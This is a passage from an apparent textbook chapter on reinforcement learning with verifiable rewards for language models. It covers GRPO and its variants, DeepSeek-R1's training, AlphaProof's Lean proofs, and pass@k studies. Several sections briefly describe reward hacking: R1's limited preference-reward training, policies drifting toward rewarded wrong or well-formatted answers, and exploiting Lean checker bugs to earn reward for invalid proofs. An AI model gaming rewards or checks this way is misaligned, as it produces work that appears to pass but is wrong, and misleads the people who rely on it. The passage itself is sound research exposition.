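The penalty is zero when the policy and the reference model give a token the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, the ratio $u$ is $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$ and the penalty is about 0.19. Averaged over tokens sampled from the policy, the penalty equals the KL divergence. For R1-Zero, the team set $\beta$ to 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. They also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty could slow the policy's drift but did not keep it close to the base model.

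GRPO's advantage over PPO is mostly practical. Guo and colleagues compared the two on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting and nearly matched GRPO after tuning, but still needed the extra network.

### A worked example

Suppose the policy answers a question eight times and two answers are right. The mean reward is $2/8 = 0.25$. The standard deviation is

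$$\sqrt{\frac{2(0.75)^2+6(0.25)^2}{8}}=\sqrt{0.1875}\approx 0.433.$$

Each of the two right answers gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx+1.73$, and each of the six wrong ones gets $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$, so the advantages sum to zero. The update pushes the probability of each right answer up more strongly than it pushes the probability of each wrong answer down.

As with a plain average baseline, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all correct or all incorrect, because every reward equals the mean. The standard deviation is also 0, so programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

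Groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect are common. If the policy solves a question with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is of this kind with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For a question that the policy solves 5% of the time, that probability is 66% with eight answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to recorded success rates on about 216,000 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would provide no training signal.

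The result changes if the reward has a second component. *EFRame* (2025) points out that when all the answers in a group are wrong, any bonus for format or length determines the whole advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. If eight wrong answers earn 0 and one of them gets a bonus of 0.01 for being short, its advantage is $+2.65$, the same as with a bonus of 1. The policy is then pushed toward the short wrong answer as strongly as it would have been toward a single right one.

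### Length and difficulty biases

Liu and colleagues identified two biases in the GRPO objective. One comes from the factor $1/|y_i|$, which divides a response's advantage evenly among its tokens. In the example above, a wrong answer has an advantage of $-0.58$, so each token gets a penalty of 0.0058 if the answer is 100 tokens long, but only 0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Because this penalty is smaller for longer wrong answers, the policy drifts towards them. Among right answers, the same factor favours short ones.

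R1-Zero's longer responses may therefore not have come entirely from better reasoning. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this explanation. It compared two simpler training methods, and the one that learned from both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than the one that learned only from right answers. It is hard to tell how much the bias affected R1-Zero, because the R1 paper writes GRPO's objective for whole responses, without the $1/|y_i|$ factor. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in several popular open-source versions of PPO, so replacing GRPO with PPO would not necessarily remove it.

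The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick show what this does when rewards are 0 or 1. Let $k$ of the $G$ answers be right, let $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ be the standard deviation, and let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the average gradients of the log-probability for right and wrong answers. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and length, the GRPO update for one question is

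$$\frac{1}{G}\left(k\cdot\frac{1-k/G}{\sigma}\,\bar s_+ - (G-k)\cdot\frac{k/G}{\sigma}\,\bar s_-\right)=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-).$$

Without the division, the update would be $\sigma^2(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$. The table gives both multipliers for a group of eight.

| Right answers | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Multiplier with division ($\sigma$) | Multiplier without division ($\sigma^2$) |
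|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

An evenly split group has the largest multiplier with or without the division, but a question with one right answer in eight gets 66% of that maximum with the division and 44% without it. GRPO therefore gives very hard and very easy questions more weight than they would have if it simply maximised average accuracy. With large groups, it maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average of $p$. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at $p=0.5$ and about 4.6 at $p=0.05$, so going from 5% to 6% on a hard question counts for more than twice as much as going from 50% to 51% on a medium one.

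Liu and colleagues' fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by length and by the standard deviation. They report that it stopped wrong answers from growing ever longer and kept reasoning performance about the same. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of training on eight GPUs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

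The length bias looks like a plain mistake, but the extra weight on hard questions may sometimes help. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with 6,000 artificial questions, GRPO improved performance on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. A developer who wants progress on problems the model rarely solves might reasonably keep the division that adds this weight.

### DAPO's changes

Another 2025 variant has the long name Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, or DAPO. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) restates its objective, which keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation but differs from GRPO in four ways:

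- Training keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer, and samples more questions to replace the rest. Olmo 3's recipe used a similar filter.
- The sum over tokens is divided by the total number of tokens in the group, not separately within each response. A token in a long wrong answer then gets the same penalty as a token in a short one.
- The upper and lower clipping limits are separate, so the upper one can be higher.
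- There is no KL penalty.

The higher upper limit is meant to let unlikely tokens gain probability faster. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the training objective gives no incentive to raise a token at 1% above 1.2% on one batch, while a token at 80% can rise to 96%. A promising but rare step in an argument therefore becomes more likely only slowly. *AgentMath* (2025) adopted the higher limit to strengthen learning on low-probability tokens that matter for complex reasoning. A typical setting is 0.28 above and 0.2 below. DeepSeek had used a much higher value for R1, setting $\epsilon$ to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage. The team found that lower values cut off the gradient for many tokens and higher ones could make training unstable.

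DAPO also reduces the reward for responses that approach the maximum length, so a correct answer can earn less if it is close to that limit. This makes the reward slightly less simple than one based only on whether the answer is right.

### One result, thousands of tokens

GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO all give every token in a response the same advantage. If a 3,000-token solution is right, the word "Let" at the start gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. If the solution is wrong, every correct step before the mistake is penalized too.

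On average this does no harm, because a token that doesn't affect the outcome appears in both right and wrong answers, and the updates to its probability cancel out. But this takes many samples, and long responses make the estimate noisier. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step with a learned process reward model, which assigns credit more precisely but brings back a neural network that the policy can exploit.

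Liu, Chen and colleagues at PayPal (2026) tried to assign credit better without another network. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, they give more credit to tokens where the policy had a close choice. For each token, they take the margin $M=p_1-p_2$ between the probabilities of the two most likely candidates. They then compute a score $h$, which is 0 for margins of 0.9 or more, 1 for margins of 0.3 or less, and linear in between. A token's weight is $4^h$ in a response with a positive advantage and $4^{-h}$ in one with a negative advantage. The method then rescales the weights to keep the average advantage per token the same.

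For example, three tokens with margins of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20 have scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. In a right answer, their weights are 1, 2 and 4. Each weight is divided by the average, 7/3, so the tokens receive 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71 times the response's advantage. In a wrong answer, the order reverses, and the first token, where the model was most confident, receives the largest share of the penalty.

On six sets of competition problems, the method raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 29.4% under GRPO to 36.0%, and accuracy improved in all five runs. A 4-billion-parameter model gained an average of 4.75 points over three runs. However, the models trained with this method wrote answers two to three times as long, and longer answers correlated with higher accuracy across all the runs. The PayPal team did not separate the two effects, so the improvement may come from longer reasoning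 rather than better credit assignment. Weighting right and wrong answers differently also means that the updates to irrelevant tokens may no longer cancel out.

### When right answers are rare

A right-or-wrong reward needs some right answers to work with. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, studied a case where these were scarce. They used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The questions required linking several facts, and the team compared three rewards:

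- Exact match gave 1 if the answer matched a reference word for word and 0 otherwise.
- Token-F1 gave partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of two fractions, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference and the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. If the reference is "Leiden University" and the model answers "University of Leiden", the fractions are 2/3 and 1, so the reward is 0.8, while exact match gives 0.
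- The third reward was token-F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format.

The team trained models with each reward using three random seeds and tested them on seven question-answering benchmarks. The untrained model got 9.2% of answers exactly right. At the latest point in training that all nine runs reached, the models trained on exact match averaged 27.1%, compared with 30.5% for token-F1 and 30.7% for token-F1 with the minimum. Exact match came last with every seed, even though it was the only reward that matched the measure used in the test.

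Jayadas and colleagues suggest that the reason is that GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group. Early in training, about 4.7% of responses were exact matches, and each group contained five responses. At that average rate, at least 79% of groups would contain no exact match and so provide no training signal. Partial credit still gives a near miss a higher reward than a hopeless answer. The models trained on exact match also had the smallest gradients with every seed, as expected if this explanation is right. But the team had not recorded the spread of rewards within groups, so it could not test the explanation directly.

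The models' behaviour differed mainly in how often they gave an answer. On questions that required several facts, the exact-match models ended 22.8% of attempts without an answer, compared with 12.7% for token-F1 and 5.0% for the version with a minimum. Under exact match, a wrong answer and no answer both earn 0, so the only reason to answer is the small chance of being exactly right. When the models answered after two searches, the most successful number of searches, the exact-match models were slightly more accurate than the other two.

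The evidence for a general rule is weak. If the reward made no difference, exact match would still come last by chance one time in 27 with all three seeds. One exact-match run also reached 31.8% after more training, so learning from a sparse reward may simply start slowly. Larger groups might help as much as partial credit. Jayadas and colleagues also cite a study of models with 3 billion parameters or more that found the opposite, with token-F1 training doing worse than exact match because the policy stopped giving final answers.

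Partial credit also accepts some wrong answers by design. In one set of runs with the same seed, token-F1 with a minimum had the highest reward and the lowest exact-match rate of the three during training, because it gave credit for well-formatted wrong answers.

### What DeepSeek put back for R1

To make R1 usable, DeepSeek restored most of what R1-Zero had left out. Guo and colleagues trained it in four stages:

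- They fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. Most began as correct R1-Zero solutions, which human annotators and DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, rewrote in a more conversational style.
- They ran reinforcement learning with answer checks, plus a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this language reward slightly lowered coding performance.
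- They fine-tuned the base model again, on about 600,000 reasoning samples from the improved model and 200,000 samples of writing, factual answers and other tasks.
- They ran reinforcement learning again, with answer checks for reasoning questions and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The table shows the scores after each stage. AlpacaEval 2 is the test scored by a judge model.

| | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
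|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1,444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After first fine-tuning | 59.0 | 1,534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After answer checks | 74.0 | 1,687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 1,746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 2,029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Training with answer checks raised the AIME score by 15 points but the IFEval score by only 0.3. In the final stage, the AlpacaEval score rose by more than 25 points and the AIME score by less than 2. R1-Zero still beat R1 on the 2024 Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, 88.1% to 78.8%, and also did better on a set of graduate-level science questions.

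DeepSeek returned to preference data for R1, but it trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by DeepSeek-V3 rather than by people. The judging prompt came from Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which R1's score then rose from 75.6 to 92.3, so some of that gain may reflect training on the benchmark's own criteria. In late January 2025, R1 also shared first place in the style-adjusted rankings of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models and vote for the better one.

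DeepSeek also found that smaller models can learn the same skills with less compute by imitation. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with large-scale reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size that only imitated R1's 800,000 training samples scored 72.6%. For smaller models, then, answer checks may help more when used to train a large model whose solutions the small one can copy.

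R1-Zero is strong evidence that automatic checks can replace preference rewards for problems with definite answers. DeepSeek still used preference rewards to train R1, which is strong evidence that it did not consider checks enough for a general assistant, although it no longer needed people to rank the responses. It used preference rewards for only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because the team had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

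## AlphaProof: proofs checked by a computer

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1-Zero's training because they are hard to check. That is true of proofs in ordinary prose, but a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs through reinforcement learning. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students.

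### A small proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and proving them. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper on AlphaProof, give a very small example. For any statements P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, then "Q and P" is true:

```
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩
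```

The first line is the statement and the second is the proof. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof `hp` of P and a proof `hq` of Q. The second line is a function that takes such a pair and returns it in the opposite order. If it returned `⟨hp, hq⟩` instead, Lean would reject it, because the first element must be a proof of Q and `hp` is a proof of P.

Writing longer proofs this way is tedious, so people mostly use tactics, which are programs that build the proof for them. For example, the tactic `decide` proves 2 + 2 ≠ 5 by calculation. Tactics can be complicated and have bugs, but Lean's kernel, a much smaller program, checks every proof they build and normally rejects a faulty one. As ammkrn explains in *What is the kernel?*, this means nobody has to trust the code behind Lean's more convenient features.

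Checking proofs in Lean makes accepted errors far rarer than answer matching does. An answer checker can accept a solution in which two mistakes cancel out, but Lean's kernel would have to accept both mistakes. Lean also needs no reference answer, so a model can train on problems that nobody has solved.

### Turning problems into formal statements

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written proofs. Reinforcement learning needed many more problems than people had written in Lean, so the team fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems into Lean. The fine-tuned model turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each.

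The team first trained the translator on about 2,500 translations by experts. To get more examples, they had it translate problems that already had an expert version, and AlphaProof, run with little compute, tried to prove the two versions equivalent. If AlphaProof succeeded, the new translation became training data. The final translator was right on its first attempt for only 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems, and for 33% of the combinatorics problems among them.

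Bad translations did little harm to training because the kernel checks proofs only against the formal statement. Suppose a problem is to show that $n^2 \ge n$ for every integer $n$, and the translation replaces "integer" with "real number". The translated statement is false at $n = 1/2$, but disproving it is still a good exercise. AlphaProof therefore tried to disprove the statement in half its attempts.

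### Searching for a proof

At each point in a proof, the network reads what remains to be proved, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps are left. AlphaProof runs the tactics in Lean, discards any that fail and adds the results to a tree of possible proofs. From each position, it next explores the tactic $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q_a + c\,\pi_a^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}.$$

The first term is $Q_a = 0.99^{T-1}$, where $T$ is the estimated number of steps left. It equals 1 when one step remains and about 0.5 when 70 remain. The second term favours tactics that the search has tried less often from this position, where $n_a$ is the number of times it has tried tactic $a$ and $n$ is the total for all tactics. The factor $c$ sets how much the search explores, and $\pi_a$ is the network's probability for the tactic. The team set $\tau$ to 200, which makes that probability nearly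 irrelevant at this point, since 50% becomes 0.997 and 1% becomes 0.977. The network's probabilities matter mainly because they determine which tactics enter the tree.

Some tactics split a goal into several parts that all need proofs. Each tactic adds a penalty of 1, but after a split only the longest branch counts. Branches of three and seven steps give a penalty of 7, while two branches of five steps give a penalty of 5, so the scoring rewards AlphaProof for dividing problems into parts of similar difficulty.

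### Learning from proofs and disproofs

When a search finds a proof or disproof, AlphaProof adds it to the training data, and the network learns to predict the tactics used and the number of steps remaining. AlphaProof discards failed attempts, whereas GRPO also makes the tokens of wrong answers less likely. A failed proof search may contain many sensible steps, and AlphaProof never penalizes them. To keep the style stable during training, a tenth of the examples still came from Mathlib.

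Like DAPO and Olmo 3, AlphaProof concentrated on problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for it. In the settings that Hubert and colleagues published, new problems and those that AlphaProof solved only sometimes had a weight of 1. The weight dropped to 0.1 for a problem that it kept failing to solve and to 0.001 for one that it had proved 12 times in a row. AlphaProof never retried a statement that it had disproved.

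This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. Translating the problems took about 100,000.

### Training on variants of one problem

When search alone could not solve a problem, the team trained a copy of AlphaProof further on that problem and on hundreds of thousands of related statements written by Gemini. Gemini first wrote simpler versions of the problem, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, then wrote further variants of the promising ones.

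The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two tests that the team kept out of training: 258 past IMO problems, excluding geometry, and 189 problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates.

| Method | Compute per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
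| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

AlphaProof clearly solved more problems when it trained on variants, but the run in the last row used a thousand times as much compute as the longest search in the table, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from the variants themselves. Performance also depended heavily on the subject. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the IMO number theory problems and 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

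### The 2024 Olympiad

The team froze AlphaProof before the 2024 IMO problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, but one was so awkward to translate that they had not finished it by the end of the first day. Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof tried to eliminate the wrong ones. It disproved 99% of them for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6.

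AlphaProof proved all three, and each took two to three days of training on variants. Human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Problem 6 was the hardest of the year, and only five contestants solved it. Another Google DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, but neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. This was the first medal-level result by an AI system.

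### Open provers since AlphaProof

Google DeepMind did not release AlphaProof's code or training data. The best-known open alternative in 2025 was DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning to write proofs as text. Hubert and colleagues report that it solved 5.3% of their Putnam problems, far below AlphaProof's result with two TPU-minutes of compute.

Open models have since become much better. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) introduced a freely downloadable model that solves 587 of the 672 problems in the full Putnam benchmark, or 87%. It has 119 billion parameters but uses only about 6.5 billion for each token. Mistral trained it first on examples and then with CISPO, a policy-gradient method related to GRPO. It also scores 87% on FATE-H, a set of graduate-level algebra problems, and 34% on the harder FATE-X. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reported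 similar scores for a closed model in late 2025, with 88% on the Putnam benchmark, 80% on FATE-H and 33% on FATE-X.

The Putnam benchmark is no longer very challenging for the strongest systems. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five systems that have reported solving all 672 problems. One of them, Aleph Prover, took an average of about six hours and $74 per problem, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026).

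Most of these newer provers are large language models that use Lean as a tool, without AlphaProof's specialised search. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) rebuilt the search-based approach on a small scale and released everything needed to reproduce it. Their prover used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute and solved 50.8% of miniF2F, an easier benchmark that the best language models solve almost completely. They consider it an open question which approach is better for the same amount of compute.

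### What can still go wrong

Lean can establish that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem says what its author meant. The team behind AlphaProof had to correct statements in miniF2F that were false or had contradictory assumptions. Contradictory assumptions are especially treacherous because anything follows from them:

```
theorem oops (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : 1 = 2 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
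```

Lean accepts this proof. The proof shows only that 1 = 2 would follow if some natural number were less than zero, and no natural number is.

Lean's conventions can also surprise a mathematician. Mathlib assigns the value 0 to any infinite sum that diverges, so 1 + 1 + 1 + … formally equals 0. One of AlphaProof's Putnam problems concerns positive numbers whose sum is $A$, with $A > 0$. That condition happens to exclude divergent sums, and AlphaProof's proof uses the convention to show this. A careless translation that allowed $A = 0$ would have let the sequence 1, 1, 1, … satisfy the problem's conditions.

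Extra assumptions are easier to detect. Lean lets users declare axioms, which it accepts without proof, and fill gaps in unfinished proofs with the placeholder `sorry`. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the editor can show a theorem as checked even when it relies on an unfinished lemma, but a single command lists every axiom behind the theorem. AlphaProof needed this safeguard because its training environment included an axiom that turns a disproof into a proof, which let the system switch to disproving a statement. Unrestricted use of that axiom would make any statement provable, so the final check ran each proof through standard Lean and allowed only Lean's three usual axioms.

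Flaws in the software are rarer, but people found several in summer 2026. On 25 July, someone published a supposed disproof in Lean of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. According to a timeline from Openwall (2026), Kiran Gopinathan identified a kernel bug three days later, and Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, submitted a fix the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) states that the bug could make the kernel accept any theorem. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug but had a different one, and Ramana Kumar, who had discovered the kernel bug, showed that one proof could exploit both.

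An invalid proof can appear to pass even when Lean's kernel is not at fault. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as checked because of a bug in a function for cutting up text. Kripner and Straka also found invalid proofs that passed Lean REPL, the program through which their prover communicated with Lean. They re-checked each proof they counted by putting it in a separate Lean file. Such flaws matter most for reinforcement learning, because a policy that happened to find one would earn reward for invalid proofs and produce more of them.

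The Lean manual advises treating unreviewed AI proofs as if someone had written them to deceive. It recommends a tool called comparator, which takes the theorem from a file the user trusts and checks whether the submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem. Comparator isolates the submitted code and can run several independently written kernels. It would not have stopped the July bug on its own, and it cannot detect a mistake in the trusted theorem.

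### Machine-checked proofs of VP ≠ VNP

In November 2026, AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain formulas. For a two-by-two table of numbers with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. Both formulas have far more terms for larger tables, but there is a fast way to compute the determinant. The proof shows that no such method exists for the permanent over ordinary numbers, because the number of operations must eventually outgrow every polynomial in the size of the table.

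Anthropic published its proof on 23 November. It consists of a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean, according to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026). OpenAI published a different proof less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). To trust the results, people need to judge only the final theorem and the definitions it depends on, which are much shorter than the full proofs.

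Anthropic says that an internal research version of Claude found the proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, and that its researchers helped with the presentation. The disclosures that 张 describes in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026) do not explain how either company trained its model. The proofs show that language models can now produce research mathematics that passes Lean's checks, but they are not evidence that training on those checks gave the models that ability.

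## Does training add ability? Repeated-sampling and random-reward tests

Training with answer checks raised the share of AIME problems that DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved from about one in six to more than three quarters. The model may have learned to solve problems that had been beyond it, or it may have become more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. To find out which, researchers in 2025 gave models without this training hundreds of attempts at each problem. They also trained models on rewards unrelated to the right answer.

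### Many attempts instead of one

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers sample $n \ge k$ answers, count the $c$ right ones and calculate

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that include a right one. If one of four answers is right, it appears in three of the six possible pairs, so pass@2 is 0.5.

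Training can raise average pass@1 and lower average pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model solves problem A with probability 0.30 and problem B with probability 0.05, and that after training these become 0.90 and 0. The averages over the two problems are:

| Attempts ($k$) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
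| 64 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The trained model does better with up to four attempts and worse with five or more. Someone who asks a question once cares about pass@1. Pass@64 matters when a program can pick out the one good attempt, as Lean did for AlphaProof.

### Base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in real models. For mathematics, they compared four base models with versions that another team had trained on GSM8K and MATH using GRPO, the group-comparison method behind R1-Zero. The base models were Alibaba's openly released Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The six test benchmarks ranged from grade-school problems to AIME 2024.

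The trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each. Once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k=128$. Two trained models with especially strong AIME results were nearly 30% ahead of their base models at $k=1$ but eventually fell behind as $k$ increased. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with images.

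They also trained models themselves, and in one run pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, gave similar results. All left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so the training fell far short of making even existing abilities reliable. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1's written solutions beat its base model at every $k$ they tested.

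Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". Part of their evidence was that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but that test used only two AIME problems. The much broader pass@k results support the claim that these trained models solved fewer different problems than the base model within a few hundred attempts.

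These results don't show that the problems the trained model no longer solved had become impossible for it, or that the base model could already solve everything the trained one could in principle. A model that solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts will still fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. When choosing each token, the team sampled only from the most likely ones, which together made up 95% of the probability, so some rare reasoning steps could never appear. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the study is weak evidence about the systems behind the new mathematical results of 2026.

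### Right answers from bad reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,024 tries.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated this and read the solutions to the hardest problems themselves. On GSM8K, the base model had found a right answer to 25 problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. For the trained model, the count was 23 of 25. In the tiny AIME 2024 samples, the base model had sound solutions to five of six problems and the trained model to four of six. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a solution that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

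Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, examined far more solutions by using a model as the judge. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024.

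That result didn't hold on every test. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and on AMC23, another school competition, the base model soon found sound solutions too. On Minerva, training brought no improvement. The judge was a model with 8 billion parameters. The team ran it several times per solution and checked some verdicts by hand, but it may still grade a base model's untidy writing more harshly. Still, AIME 2025 is one of the better tests available because it came out after Qwen2.5.

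Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning ends in a right answer, $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does, and $q$ the share of responses with sound reasoning. With large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\frac{(1-q)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for sound reasoning,}\qquad \frac{-q(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for flawed reasoning,}$$

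where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $q=0.25$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.2$, these come to $+1.08$ and $-0.36$. Sound reasoning becomes more common as long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$.

This holds only on average. In the same example, a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer gets an advantage of $+1.29$, the same as a sound one. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but the judge still found flawed reasoning in a substantial fraction of the responses.

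### Longer training on more kinds of task

Another reply is that the training was too short and too narrow. NVIDIA made this case with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). As the technical report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes, NVIDIA took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate R1 and trained it for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

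Long runs tend to stall because the model's answers become too similar for GRPO to learn from their differences. NVIDIA therefore used a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, along with DAPO's higher upper clipping limit and a small KL penalty. The team periodically reset the penalty's reference model to the latest policy, as DeepSeek had done for R1-Zero. One reset restored programming scores after a sharp fall.

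Accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) improved by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The puzzle result suggests that training can do more in areas where the starting model is weak. But gains in pass@1 can't refute Yue and colleagues, who also found them. Wen and colleagues report that the ProRL team found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged losses in pass@k. They cite another NVIDIA project, AceReason-Nemotron, as stronger counter-evidence, because its pass@k improved for $k$ up to 1,024, with a lasting lead on recent programming problems.

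### How rare solutions disappear

Training lowers pass@k at large $k$ partly because it samples only a few answers for each problem. A group of eight responses may contain two common solutions but miss a rare correct one. The update makes the common solutions more likely, and since probabilities must add up to 1, the rare one usually becomes less likely.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, worked out how often this can happen. Let $\mu$ be the chance that a response is correct and $\tau$ the chance that it uses a particular rare correct approach. The probability that a group of $N$ responses contains both right and wrong answers, and so produces an update, but misses the rare approach is

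$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N.$$

The first term is the probability of missing the rare approach. The other two remove the groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong. With $\mu=0.5$ and $\tau=0.05$, the result is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. Very small groups often produce no update, and large ones usually include the rare approach, so the commonly used sizes in between are the most likely to produce an update that misses it.

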